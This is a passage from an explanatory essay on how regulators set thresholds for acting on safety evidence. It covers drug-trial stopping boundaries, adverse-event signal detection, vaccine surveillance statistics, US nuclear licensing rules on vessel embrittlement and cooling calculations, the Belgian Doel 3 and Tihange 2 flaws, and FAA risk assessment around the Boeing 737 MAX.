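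If it did, the simplest estimate is one severe injury per 14,000 patients, or about 70 per million. The 95% range runs from about 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 550,000. Pfizer could have narrowed it only by giving the drug to thousands more people.

Pfizer also had reasons from outside the trials to doubt the pill. *Oral small-molecule GLP-1 receptor agonists* reports that Pfizer had dropped a related pill, lotiglipron, in 2023 after it raised liver enzymes, while large trials of a competitor's pill, orforglipron, had produced no Hy's law signal. Dropping a safe pill would harm patients less if a similar drug without the problem might soon be available. The trials that produced the case were also only phase 1 studies, according to Fierce Biotech's *Pfizer axes oral GLP-1 asset over liver injury*, so Pfizer had yet to pay for its most expensive trials. Stopping was probably reasonable even if the pill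 was probably safe, because it might have treated millions of people who were not in immediate danger. But Pfizer was deciding how to spend its own money, and a regulator would have needed legal grounds to make it stop.

### When to stop a patient's treatment, and when to stop the trial

Within a trial, the lowest threshold is for taking an individual patient off the drug. The FDA liver guidance suggests that doctors consider doing so if the liver enzymes ALT or AST exceed eight times the upper limit of normal, or stay above five times for more than two weeks. Three times the limit is enough if the patient also has symptoms such as nausea and fatigue, or signs that the liver isn't working properly. Doctors don't stop the drug at the first small rise, partly because they would then never learn whether patients' livers adapt. The FDA acknowledged that nobody had systematically tested these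 cutoffs in advance.

The question of whether to stop the whole trial usually goes to a data and safety monitoring board, a group of outside experts who see the results by treatment group while the company and the trial doctors remain blinded. The board meets several times, and each look at the results adds another chance of a false alarm. If the board uses a test with a 5% false alarm rate for a single look, and repeats it at five evenly spaced looks, a drug with no effect has a 14% chance of appearing to differ from placebo at least once.

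Stopping boundaries fix this by requiring stronger evidence at every look, so that the chance of a false alarm at any point in the trial stays at 5%. The Pocock boundary uses the same threshold each time. With five looks, the board stops if a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance less than 1.6% of the time. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary starts with an extremely strict threshold of about 0.0005% at the first look, then relaxes it to 0.13% at the second and 4.1% at the last. Trialists like it because it makes stopping on early flukes very unlikely and keeps the final threshold close to 5%.

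That strictness suits claims of benefit better than warnings of harm. Suppose that at the second look 12 patients have died on the drug and 3 on placebo, in groups of equal size. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, about 3.5% of the time, so the result crosses neither boundary. Boards therefore often use a looser boundary for harm. If they stopped whenever chance had less than a 2.5% probability of producing at least as large an excess of deaths on the drug, they would stop this trial. Over five looks, they would also stop about 7% of trials of harmless drugs. Boards treat these boundaries as guides, and can recommend stopping before the results reach one or continuing after they do.

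### Counting reports without knowing how many people took the drug

Once a drug is on sale, there is usually no control group. Doctors, patients and companies send reports of suspected reactions to a database, and nobody knows exactly how many people took the drug without trouble. The usual workaround is to compare the mix of reports. In the method described by Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, an analyst takes the share of a drug's reports that concern one reaction and divides it by the same share for other drugs. Here is an invented example:

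| | Liver failure | Other reactions | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 8 | 392 | 400 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 199,000 | 200,000 |

PRR = (8 / 400) ÷ (1,000 / 200,000) = 2% ÷ 0.5% = 4

Liver failure makes up four times as large a share of the new drug's reports as of other drugs' reports, so the PRR is 4. Evans and colleagues require at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4 for a signal. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from those expected if the drug and the reaction were unrelated. Here it is about 15, with the standard correction for small numbers. With 3 liver failures among 150 reports, the PRR would still be 4 but chi-squared would be only 4.1, so three cases would barely qualify as a signal.

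According to *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a common alternative is to require at least three or five reports and a 95% confidence interval entirely above 1. In the example, the interval runs from 2 to 8. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has used a minimum of three reports for drugs under additional monitoring and five for the rest, so it accepts more false leads for the drugs it knows less about.

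Many signals are false leads. When Evans and colleagues applied their criteria to three years of reports on 15 new drugs in Britain's Yellow Card database, they got 481 signals. About 70% were reactions that doctors already knew about, 13% probably came from the illness under treatment, and 17%, or about 80 signals, needed further evaluation. A signal is a reason to investigate, and European regulators may respond by doing nothing, requesting a study, changing the label or imposing urgent restrictions.

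The EMA has a list of "designated medical events", which are serious conditions that are often caused by drugs. Its staff give reports of these events special attention whatever the statistics show, according to EMA's *Signal management*. The reasoning is much the same as for the single-case rule in trials.

The PRR has weaknesses that no threshold can fix. Doctors fail to report many reactions. If they missed the same fraction for every drug and every reaction, the ratio would be unaffected, but they are more likely to report a strange illness in a patient taking a new drug than a familiar illness in a patient taking an old one. Publicity can also distort the ratio in either direction. If a news story about liver failure tripled the liver reports for the new drug in the example, the PRR would rise from 4 to about 11.5 even if no more patients were injured. If a story about headaches instead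 prompted 800 headache reports, the PRR for liver failure would fall to 1.3 and the signal would disappear.

The ratio also doesn't measure how dangerous the drug is. A PRR of 4 could come from eight liver failures among 10,000 users, which would be a disaster, or from eight among 10 million, which might be fewer than expected without the drug. To decide whether to stop a drug, a regulator needs to get the number of users from another source, such as prescription records.

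Europe's recent rule changes mainly require more companies to look for signals, rather than altering how many reports are enough. From 2018, the EMA ran a pilot in which only companies with drugs on a short list had to look for them in EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected reactions. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2025) set updated requirements for every company with an authorized drug, most of which took effect on February 12, 2026, according to the MHRA, Britain's drug regulator. According to EMA slides, companies no longer send the agency separate notices of signals from the database but include what they find in their own safety reviews.

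### Testing vaccines every week

Health agencies have better data for vaccines. In the United States, the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a collaboration between the CDC and several health care organizations, uses medical records. Its analysts therefore know how many people received each vaccine and can estimate how many would have fallen ill anyway. They want to check the data every week because millions of people may receive a new vaccine within months, but they then face the same problem of repeated looks as a monitoring board, and they look far more often.

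The statistician Martin Kulldorff and his colleagues developed a test for this, the maximized sequential probability ratio test, or maxSPRT. At each look, the analyst compares the number of cases so far, c, with the number expected without any effect of the vaccine, μ. If c is larger than μ, the analyst calculates

LLR = μ − c + c × ln(c/μ)

This is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Nobody knows in advance how much a harmful vaccine would raise the risk, so the test uses whichever increase fits the data best (hence "maximized"). This makes the evidence against the vaccine look stronger, so the threshold has to be higher to compensate.

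The analyst also decides beforehand when surveillance will end. If it ends once 10 cases would be expected, a threshold of about 3.47 keeps the total chance of a false alarm at 5%, however often the analyst looks. That corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 32. The number of cases needed then depends on how many were expected by that date:

| Cases expected so far | Cases needed for a signal under maxSPRT | Cases needed if the analyst looks only once, at that point |
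|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 |
| 10 | 20 | 16 |

Checking the data constantly therefore requires a few more cases to produce a signal, which is a small drawback compared with waiting until surveillance ends to check. A single case could produce a signal only if fewer than about 0.012 cases had been expected. Analysts sometimes require at least three or four cases regardless, so that one misdiagnosis can't produce a signal.

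The 5% guarantee covers only chance, and it holds only if the expected count is right. If an analyst expects one case when the true background is two, the probability of seeing five or more by a given date rises from 0.4% to 5%, even if the vaccine has no effect. Background rates from earlier years can be wrong because doctors have since started looking harder for an illness, or because the people who get vaccinated first are older and sicker than average. The Datalink also tests many illnesses for each vaccine, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm is higher than 5%. When a signal appears, as one did for stroke after a COVID-19 booster in 2023, investigators check the diagnoses in the medical records and compare the weeks just after vaccination with later weeks in similar people.

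## How far a measurement may depart from a validated calculation: the rules in nuclear licensing

Drug regulators compare the number of illnesses with the number they would expect without the drug, while the NRC mostly compares measurements with calculations. For example, a reactor's owner uses computer programs that engineers have checked against smaller experiments to calculate whether the fuel would survive a break in the largest pipe. The NRC approves both the programs and the results, and a plant's license conditions list the programs it may use. If a measurement disagrees with a program's prediction, the plant may be less safe than the NRC assumed in licensing it, even though every part is working.

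Two US rules set how large a disagreement between measurement and calculation must be before a plant's owner has to act. One covers the steel of the reactor vessel, and the other covers emergency cooling.

### Predicting how brittle a vessel has become

Emergency cooling systems are not designed to cope with a broken reactor vessel, so the vessel must not break. Its steel is tough when hot and brittle when cold, and neutrons from the core gradually raise the temperature below which it is brittle. The vessel would be most at risk in an emergency that suddenly cooled its hot inner surface while the pressure was high, which engineers call pressurized thermal shock. The inner surface would contract, and an existing flaw could spread through the full thickness of the wall.

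To track the change, owners keep capsules of sample steel inside the vessel. From time to time they remove a capsule and break its notched samples with a swinging hammer to find the temperature at which a sample absorbs 30 foot-pounds of energy as it breaks. The shift is the rise in that temperature since the steel was new.

The capsules provide only a few measurements for each vessel, so the NRC also relies on a trend curve, a formula that uses the neutron dose, the operating temperature and the steel's copper, nickel, manganese and phosphorus content to predict the shift. Engineers fitted it to results that US plants had submitted through about 2002. Measured shifts scatter around its predictions with a standard deviation of 19 to 26°F, depending on the type of steel.

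Section 50.61a of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Alternate fracture toughness requirements for protection against pressurized thermal shock events*, lets owners of existing pressurized-water reactors use this curve with looser limits on brittleness than the standard rule sets. In exchange, they must check whether their own samples match the curve.

### Three tests of the samples

The owner checks each batch of steel separately, and includes samples of the same batch from other US plants. If there are fewer than three measurements at different neutron doses, the owner uses the curve without checking it. Otherwise the owner subtracts the predicted shift from each measured shift and applies three tests to the differences. In these tests, n is the number of measurements and σ is the standard deviation for that type of steel.

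| Test | What it detects | The batch fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Steel that is more brittle than predicted at every dose | The average difference exceeds 2.33σ/√n |
| Slope | Steel that falls further behind the prediction as the dose rises | The slope of the differences against the logarithm of dose, divided by its standard error, exceeds a limit (31.82 for three measurements, 6.96 for four, 3.14 for eight) |
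| Outlier | One or two samples far above the prediction | The largest or second-largest difference, divided by σ, exceeds its limit (2.81 and 1.73 for four measurements) |

Each test has a significance level of 1%, so a batch of steel that follows the curve should fail it about one time in 100. Steel that is less brittle than predicted can't fail the test, because the NRC tests only for errors in the dangerous direction.

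The NRC first proposed the mean test alone. Its *Alternate Fracture Toughness Requirements for Protection Against Pressurized Thermal Shock Events* (2008) explains that an average can't show whether a steel has started to become brittle faster than predicted at high doses. Detecting this could be especially important for plants that run past their original license period, so the NRC added the other two tests.

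Here is an invented example for a steel plate with a σ of 21.2°F:

| Neutron dose (10¹⁹ per square centimeter) | Predicted shift (°F) | Measured shift (°F) | Difference (°F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 65 | 5 |
| 1 | 80 | 92 | 12 |
| 2 | 100 | 125 | 25 |
| 4 | 115 | 149 | 34 |

The average difference is 19°F, below the limit of 24.7°F. The largest difference is 1.6 standard deviations and the second-largest is 1.2, so the plate passes the outlier test too. But the differences grow by about 10°F each time the dose doubles, with a standard error of 0.77°F. The ratio of that increase to its standard error is 12.9, above the limit of 6.96, so the plate fails the slope test. None of the four measurements would have looked alarming alone. If the middle two differences were swapped, the ratio would drop to 1.5 and the plate would pass all three tests.

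With so few samples, a pass is weak evidence. Suppose a batch of this plate is 20°F more brittle than predicted at every dose. If the scatter is as the test assumes, the mean test would detect this 24% of the time with three samples and 63% with eight. With three samples, the slope test is even weaker, because its statistic can exceed the limit of 31.82 only if the differences lie almost exactly on a line.

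The NRC knowingly accepted that its test would miss some warnings. Its older rule used a significance level of about 2.5%, which made it easier for a batch to fail. NRC's *Technical Basis for Regulatory Guidance on the Alternate Pressurized Thermal Shock Rule* justifies the change on the grounds that the new curve had better support than the old one, and that an owner whose steel fails has few ways to find out why, all of them expensive, slow or limited. The NRC therefore chose the threshold partly to spare owners the burden of false alarms.

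The NRC also applied the tests to 159 existing sets of measurements, the same data engineers had used to fit the curve. Eleven sets failed the mean test, seven failed the outlier test and two failed the slope test. Chance should produce one or two failures of each test, so the slope failures could easily be due to chance, but most of the mean failures probably aren't. The NRC suspected that some laboratories had mismeasured the steel before it went into the reactor. An error in that initial measurement would add the same error to every later shift, which would affect the mean but not the slope.

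### What happens after a failed test

A failed test doesn't shut the reactor down. The owner must review all the data for that batch, including its chemistry and the measurements from before irradiation, and propose its own values for the shift. It must submit these within two years of removing the capsule, and the NRC must approve them as a license amendment. The owner needs separate approval before running a vessel beyond the brittleness limits. It may have to reduce the number of neutrons reaching the wall, modify equipment, or heat the vessel to restore some of its toughness.

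Regulators have good reason not to order an immediate shutdown after a failed test, because someone may have mislabeled the samples, cut them in the wrong direction or recorded the wrong copper content. Adjusting the prediction to match mistaken data would make it less accurate.

Industry groups thought this was a reason to drop the check altogether. They argued that any discrepancy was probably an error in the sample, and that a curve based on every plant's data was more reliable than one set of measurements. The NRC disagreed because it wanted to know whether the steel in a particular vessel behaved as the curve predicted. The industry may well have been right about most discrepancies, but a curve that is right on average can still be wrong for one vessel, and without the check nobody could identify that vessel.

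The check also depends on owners testing their samples. *Impacts of Embrittlement on Reactor Pressure Vessel Integrity from a Risk-Informed Perspective* (Rudland, Hiser and colleagues, 2022) examines the older trend curve, from the 1980s, used in the standard rule. The curve increasingly underpredicts embrittlement at high doses, and many owners had postponed the sample tests that would show by how much. If US pressurized-water reactors run for 80 years, about 60% of them will pass the dose at which the underprediction begins.

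For 21 plants, chosen mainly for their high doses, the NRC staff estimated that the yearly chance of thermal shock cracking through the vessel wall was still less than a tenth of the one-in-a-million criterion. They also warned that the uncertainties were large and that missing tests made them larger. Even a complete set of samples would reveal only embrittlement, not the kind of acid corrosion that had eaten most of the way through the vessel head at Davis-Besse, an Ohio reactor, by 2002.

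### The 50°F rule

Reactor fuel is ceramic pellets inside thin metal tubes called cladding. If a pipe breaks and the coolant escapes, emergency pumps must refill the vessel before the cladding gets too hot. Section 50.46 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, limits the calculated peak cladding temperature to 2,200°F.

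When anyone finds an error in the calculation, or changes it, the owner must estimate the effect on that peak temperature. If the difference is more than 50°F, it is "significant", and the owner must report it within 30 days and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action. Smaller differences can wait for an annual report.

The owner must also add up small errors without regard to sign. If one correction raises the peak temperature by 30°F and another lowers it by 25°F, the net change is only 5°F, but the total is 55°F and therefore significant. This makes sense because two mistakes that offset each other still show that the calculation is less reliable than people thought.

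Whether a plant may keep running depends mostly on the 2,200°F limit. Suppose one plant's calculated peak is 1,900°F, and its owner finds an error that made this figure 150°F too low. The owner must report the error promptly, but the plant still meets the limit. At another plant, the calculated peak is 2,190°F and the owner finds that it is only 15°F too low. That error isn't significant by itself, but correcting it puts the peak over the limit, so the owner must propose immediate steps to comply. The NRC can also restrict operation if it finds that a plant's cooling calculations don't meet the rule.

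### Fuel that conducted heat worse than the codes assumed

Uranium fuel conducts heat less well as it is used, so the pellets run hotter and hold more heat when an accident begins. This happens partly because radiation damages the fuel and fission products build up inside it. Many NRC-approved computer programs, known as codes, left this effect out.

Paul Clifford of the NRC staff said at a February 2013 meeting that this had happened because the measurements were inconclusive when the NRC approved the older codes (NRC, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Thermal Hydraulic Phenomena Subcommittee*, 2013). Measurements of the temperature inside heavily used fuel came from the Halden research reactor in Norway, and little of that data existed before the 1990s.

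The codes had nevertheless correctly predicted how much gas fuel releases into its cladding tube as it is used. Laboratories can measure this gas by puncturing a used rod. Hotter fuel releases more gas, so a code that underestimated the fuel's temperature should have predicted too little gas. But the speed at which gas moves through the fuel is hard to measure, so engineers adjusted the assumed speed until the predictions matched the measurements. The correct gas predictions therefore hid the error in the temperature, which was what mattered for emergency cooling.

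The NRC alerted the industry on October 8, 2009. Westinghouse, which supplied codes to many plants, reviewed its data and concluded that there was reasonable assurance of safe operation, according to a later NRC inspection. But in December 2011 the company reported that the effect could raise the peak cladding temperature at one plant by more than 100°F, at least twice the threshold for a significant error.

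The following February, the NRC wrote to 11 plants that used Westinghouse's codes and had reported peaks above 2,000°F. It gave them until March 19 to provide corrected analyses, and said its staff would recommend operating restrictions for any plant that failed to show it met the rules. Another 23 plants received copies. Choosing these 11 plants made sense because an error of 100 or 200°F mattered most where the margin was smallest.

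By the 2013 meeting, the NRC had received 50 to 60 reports. Some showed little or no effect, while others showed an effect of 200 or 300°F. Several utilities had promised to redo their analyses between 2015 and 2017, and the staff were mostly content to wait. Chris Jackson, an NRC official, said that an effect of 20°F did not justify forcing a plant to act sooner, but that 200°F or more might. Some fuel suppliers had already switched to codes that included the effect, and others added a penalty to their results. Westinghouse later won approval for a new code.

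The 50°F rule had been in force throughout, but it applies only after someone has accepted that the calculation contains an error and estimated its size. Data showing the problem had been accumulating since the 1990s. Clifford blamed the continued use of old codes outside the conditions for which they had been tested. The NRC had allowed fuel to produce up to 62 gigawatt-days of energy per ton of uranium, when the publicly available temperature data went up to only about 40. Withdrawing a code's approval was also hard, because plant licenses cited the code and another rule limits new demands on existing plants.

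To address this, the staff made new approvals conditional. GE's fuel business must now write to the NRC every five years about any new data, and show whether it changes the predictions or uncertainties of its newest code. Sam Armijo, a member of the advisory committee, worried that this would become perpetual requalification with no benefit to safety. The committee's consultant, Graham Wallis, added that it might discourage research, since every discovery would create more work. Another member, William Shack, replied that the point of looking at new data was to find out whether it changed the answer. A short letter every five years seems a small burden, given how long the regulator took to take up the heat problem.

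Neither section 50.61a nor the 50°F rule had changed by July 2026. The NRC had drafted a replacement for much of section 50.46, with requirements that would account for all known ways fuel degrades. However, the NRC's *Licensing Safety Analysis for Loss-of-Coolant Accidents* (2025) reports that the commissioners sent the draft back to the staff in April 2024. Separate work on rules for more highly enriched fuel could still affect section 50.46.

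### Doel 3 and Tihange 2

In summer 2012, the Belgian utility Electrabel used ultrasound to look for cracks just under the lining of the reactor vessel at Doel 3, near Antwerp. It found about 8,000 signs of flaws deeper in the steel. An inspection of a similar vessel at Tihange 2, near Liège, found about 2,000 more.

Electrabel concluded that the flaws were hydrogen flakes, small cracks that form when hydrogen is trapped in a large piece of steel as it cools after forging. This would mean they had been there since the 1970s. They lay nearly parallel to the vessel wall, which made them less dangerous, because the pressure inside a vessel pulls along the wall and barely opens cracks parallel to it. The Belgian regulator, the Federal Agency for Nuclear Control (FANC), allowed both reactors to restart in May 2013 but required more tests on steel with flakes.

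Electrabel could not cut samples from a working vessel, and its surveillance capsules held steel without flakes. It therefore took part of a French steam generator forging that the manufacturer had rejected because of flakes and exposed it to neutrons in a research reactor. The steel became considerably more brittle than the trend curve predicted. Electrabel shut both reactors in March 2014.

The result could mean that flakes make steel more sensitive to neutrons, in which case both vessels might be more brittle than calculated. Alternatively, the French forging might be unusual for some other reason. To find out, Electrabel irradiated a German forging that also contained flakes, and it embrittled about as much as predicted. The capsules from Doel 3 and Tihange 2 had shown no unusual embrittlement either. FANC accepted that flakes were not the cause and that the French sample did not represent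 the Belgian vessels. In November 2015 it allowed the reactors to restart.

Critics objected that Electrabel had chosen the French steel as a stand-in and rejected it only after it gave an unwelcome result. The complaint is serious because the comparison included only two flaked forgings, and one of them had given the unwelcome result. That is weak evidence for calling it the exception, and nobody had firmly established why it was different. The capsules were better evidence about the Belgian steel, but they couldn't show how that steel behaved around a flake.

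FANC also relied on calculations in which Electrabel had added the sample's extra embrittlement as a precaution and still found that the vessels met the safety criteria. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States checked the structural analysis for FANC and also found it acceptable. This was the strongest part of the case, because it would hold even if the critics were right that the French steel was representative.

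A second dispute was about whether the flaws were growing. The materials scientist Ilse Tweer, writing for the Greens in the European Parliament, doubted that they dated from manufacture, because inspectors at the time had not reported them. Two other scientists, Walter Bogaerts and Digby Macdonald, suggested that hydrogen from the cooling water might be enlarging them. The official count had risen to about 13,000 at Doel 3 and 3,000 at Tihange 2. Electrabel and FANC replied that the count had risen because inspectors had made their equipment more sensitive, and that repeat inspections with the same settings showed no growth. Those repeat inspections should have detected rapid growth, but they could not exclude very slow growth.

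Germany's reactor safety commission said in April 2016 that it could not confirm that the safety margins would hold in every accident. The German environment minister asked Belgium to shut the reactors until the remaining questions were settled, but FANC refused. In 2018, after further exchanges with Belgian experts, the commission no longer had safety objections.

Doel 3 closed in September 2022 and Tihange 2 a few months later, both under Belgium's nuclear phase-out law. They had run for about 14 reactor-years since the second restart without a vessel failure. By the rule of three, that record excludes only a failure rate above roughly one in five per reactor-year, so it is very weak evidence about who was right.

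## How long operation may continue while a fault is unresolved

When the NRC learned that fuel codes left out a heating effect, it let several utilities take years to redo their analyses. Regulators often allow such delays because a fault can be too dangerous to leave uncorrected for the life of a product but not dangerous enough to justify stopping operation immediately. Aviation and nuclear regulators have methods for calculating how long the delay may last.

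In the basic calculation, if a fault causes a disaster once in 10 million hours and the regulator will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster before the repair, the product may run for 1,000 hours. It is difficult to estimate how often a fault leads to disaster, especially when nobody fully understands the fault.

### How the FAA turns a fault into a deadline

Until 2011, FAA engineers had no formal method for most faults in large aircraft and relied mainly on judgment, according to the FAA's *Risk Assessment Methodology for Transport Category Airplanes*. They now use the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). A draft revision of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* works through an invented fault in a small airliner, in which a capacitor above the cabin ceiling sometimes short-circuits and could start a fire that the crew can't reach.

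| Input | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Event rate | 9 short circuits in 8.64 million flight hours |
| Aircraft | 335, on average, over the fleet's remaining life |
| Flying time | 2.1 hours a day |
| Remaining life | 12,053 days (33 years) |
| Chance that a short circuit leads to a crash | 0.005 |
| Share of the people aboard who die in such a crash | 0.68 |

Multiplying the first four numbers gives about 8.8 short circuits over the fleet's remaining life. Multiplying by the chance of a crash gives 0.044 crashes, and multiplying by the share of those aboard who die gives 0.03. The FAA calls this figure "weighted events", where a crash that kills everyone aboard counts as one. For aircraft that carry 150 people or more, engineers also multiply by the number aboard to get expected deaths.

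This total is the fleet risk. The individual risk, the chance that a passenger dies in any one flight hour, is the event rate times the last two inputs, or about 3.5 in a billion here. The FAA needs both measures because a fault in thousands of aircraft could kill many people while adding little to each passenger's risk, and a fault in five aircraft could add a lot to each passenger's risk while killing few people.

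| Decision | Fleet risk guideline | Individual risk guideline, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Does the fault need a mandatory fix? | 3 deaths, or 0.02 weighted events, over the fleet's remaining life | 1 in 10 million |
| May aircraft fly until the fix is installed? | 3 deaths, or 0.02 weighted events, before the fix; a third of that if the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic airline accident | Above 1 in a million, consider urgent action; above 1 in 100,000, no passenger flights at all |

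The capacitor's fleet risk of 0.03 exceeds 0.02, so it appears to need a mandatory fix. The maker needs a year to prepare one and operators get two more years to install it, so the average aircraft flies with the fault for two years. The fleet risk over that time is 0.003, far below the guideline. At its current size, the fleet could fly for about 13 years before the risk reached 0.02.

That answer depends heavily on a guess. The engineer in the FAA's hypothetical example got 0.005 by assuming that one in 20 capacitors that burn through their case would start an uncontrollable fire. The example's worksheet lists that probability as one in four. With one in four, the risk before the fix rises to 0.015, and the fleet would reach the guideline in about 2.6 years instead of 13. The worksheet's own answer of 400 days doesn't follow from either figure. Nobody in the example has seen such a fire,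 so the record isn't enough to show which guess is better.

The FAA asks engineers for best estimates and discourages deliberately cautious ones, because exaggerating one risk would draw resources away from others. It also recommends repeating the risk calculation with high and low values when an input rests on judgment, especially one about human reliability. The guidelines don't bind the Corrective Action Review Board, which can weigh other factors, and the FAA can issue some airworthiness directives before anyone has done the calculation.

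The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that, in practice, officials compared only the single best estimate with the guideline. They could therefore treat a well-measured risk of 2.5 deaths the same as a guess of 2.5 that might really be 50. The National Academies also found no documented independent review of the calculations or the decisions based on them, and recommended that the FAA study how to introduce one.

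### Europe's limits on exposure

European guidance to rule 21.A.3B, which covers unsafe conditions and airworthiness directives, sets the deadline from the risk to each aircraft:

| Chance of a catastrophe from the defect, per flight hour | Average flying time allowed | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 million | 3,000 hours | 12 months |
| 1 in 10 million | 1,500 hours | 6 months |
| 1 in 1 million | 150 hours | 3 weeks |
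| 1 in 100,000 | 15 hours | Return to base |

In every row, the rate times the hours is 0.00015. An aircraft that flies 60,000 hours at the accepted rate of one fatal accident in 10 million hours has a 0.006 chance of such an accident over its life, so each defect may add 0.00015, or 2.5% of that chance. AEC's *Reaction time evaluation for events governed by wear out processes*, a set of slides on the guidance, describes the aim as confining the extra risk to a small fraction of the aircraft's life.

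The European limit does not depend on fleet size. For 1,000 aircraft, it would permit an expected 0.15 crashes before the fix. If each crash killed 150 people, that would be about 22 expected deaths, compared with the FAA's guideline of three. For a fleet of only a few aircraft, the European limit is stricter than the FAA's.

### The 737 MAX after the first crash

On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia. Software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. That sensor, which had been refurbished, was reading 21 degrees too high, so MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly.

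In early November the FAA issued an emergency directive that reminded pilots how to stop a runaway stabilizer, the tail surface that MCAS moved. It had also decided that the permanent remedy was to redesign MCAS. On December 3 its engineers completed a TARAM analysis, which the review board considered eight days later. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, the engineers assumed that the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft with a life of 30 years, and that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly if MCAS activated wrongly. They projected more than 15 fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths if MCAS was not redesigned, even with the directive in place.

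This was nearly 1,000 times the guideline of three deaths, so MCAS had to change. The board still had to decide whether the aircraft could fly in the meantime. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019. Boeing was aiming to have the software redesigned by April 12, according to Insurance Journal's (2020) report on the Transportation Department inspector general's review.

The projected risk is much lower over a few months. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is one per 9,600 aircraft-years. If about 400 aircraft had flown for the seven months until July, the chance of a crash would have been about 2.4%. The expected number of deaths would have been about five, somewhat above the draft handbook's guideline of three and well above its guideline of one for preventing a second airline disaster. But an official who trusted the inputs could have believed the fleet would very probably reach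 July without a crash.

Airlines kept flying the MAX while Boeing delivered more, and the worldwide fleet grew by nearly 150 aircraft in five months, to 387. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another false sensor reading activated MCAS. The two crashes killed 346 people. The chance of a crash between the board's meeting and that day had been about 1%, based on the FAA's figures.

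### The assumption about pilots

The figure of one pilot in 100 was the weakest input. Boeing had evidence against it from 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. In its guidance, the FAA expected pilots to recognize and react to a runaway stabilizer within four seconds. The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared the test with the FAA. Boeing had also judged, during development, that repeated false activations were no worse than a single one.

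One test pilot can't establish a failure rate for thousands of airline pilots, but the FAA had no good data for its own figure either. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight* reports that FAA engineers began asking Boeing detailed questions about MCAS in early January 2019, so they had calculated the risk before they fully understood the system.

They could have seen a warning in the short operating record. By the first crash, the MAX fleet had flown for fewer than 200 aircraft-years, so its crash rate was about 50 times the engineers' projection of one crash in 9,600 aircraft-years. One crash is a poor basis for estimating a rate, and pilots knew more about the danger after the directive than before it. But if the projected rate had been correct all along, the chance of a crash so early would have been only about 2%.

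The table below applies the European limit to three possible crash rates, assuming that each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year:

| Assumption | Crash rate per flight hour | Crashes over the fleet's life | Flying time under the European limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pilot in 100 fails to respond correctly | 1 in 29 million | 15 | 17 months |
| 1 pilot in 10 fails | 1 in 2.9 million | 150 | 7 weeks |
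| The record before the directive continues | 1 in 600,000 | 720 | 11 days |

Under the FAA's assumption about pilots, the European method would have allowed even more time than Boeing wanted. Its stricter-looking deadlines would not have helped, because both methods need the input that was wrong.

The directive also helped less than the FAA hoped, because a pilot could recognize the problem, begin the right procedure and still lose the aircraft. According to Ethiopian investigators, the second crew cut off electric power to the stabilizer, as the procedure required, but then couldn't move it back by hand and restored the power.

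In 2023 the inspector general reported that the FAA still lacked measured data on how pilots react to abnormal situations and had not updated the guidance for its risk assessments in over a decade. The people who collect such data need to be independent of the manufacturer. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the agency was deciding whether to let the MAX return to service.

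### Why other countries grounded it first

China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, noting that two new aircraft of the same type had crashed soon after takeoff. The European regulator followed on March 12 because it could not rule out a common cause. The FAA waited until March 13, when satellite data and evidence from the wreckage linked the crashes. Flying reported that FAA engineers had recommended grounding the aircraft sooner, but senior officials wanted more detailed flight data.

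The FAA had some reason to wait. The first raw data were hard to compare with the fuller record from Lion Air, and early information about how the crew had configured the aircraft suggested that MCAS might not be involved, according to the inspector general's account quoted in Phelps's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*. Sawt Beirut's *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash* reports that FAA officials were frustrated that other countries had acted without data linking the accidents.

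But the FAA did not need a proven link to justify a short halt. Suppose that all other causes together produce one crash in 10 million flight hours. Even with the FAA's figure of one pilot in 100, the chance that MCAS had caused the second crash was about one in four, before considering how similar the two flights looked. With one pilot in 10, the chance was nearly 80%. Grounding the fleet for three days would have cost airlines money, but officials could have lifted the grounding as soon as the data suggested another cause.

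According to HSToday, the inspector general nevertheless concluded that the FAA acted in line with its process after the crashes. This conclusion supports the officials, but it is equally a reason to criticize the process they followed.

In 2023, bird strikes on two Boeing MAX flights triggered a device that protects the engine, and smoke filled the cabin of one plane and the cockpit of the other. One FAA team wanted to change takeoff procedures until a permanent fix was ready, according to AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*. The team with the final say refused because the change could add to pilots' workload and create new dangers. Boeing and the engine maker expect to finish installing a software fix by mid-2028.

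In June 2026 the inspector general found that the FAA had followed its policy but that the review board had not addressed all of its accident investigators' concerns, including that the risk assessment relied too heavily on human judgment. The FAA agreed to the inspector general's recommendations, which included making sure pilots know about the device and train for smoke. No further case had occurred by January 2026, which is mildly reassuring. But the device activates only after serious engine damage, so most flights do not test it.

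### Core damage frequency and near misses

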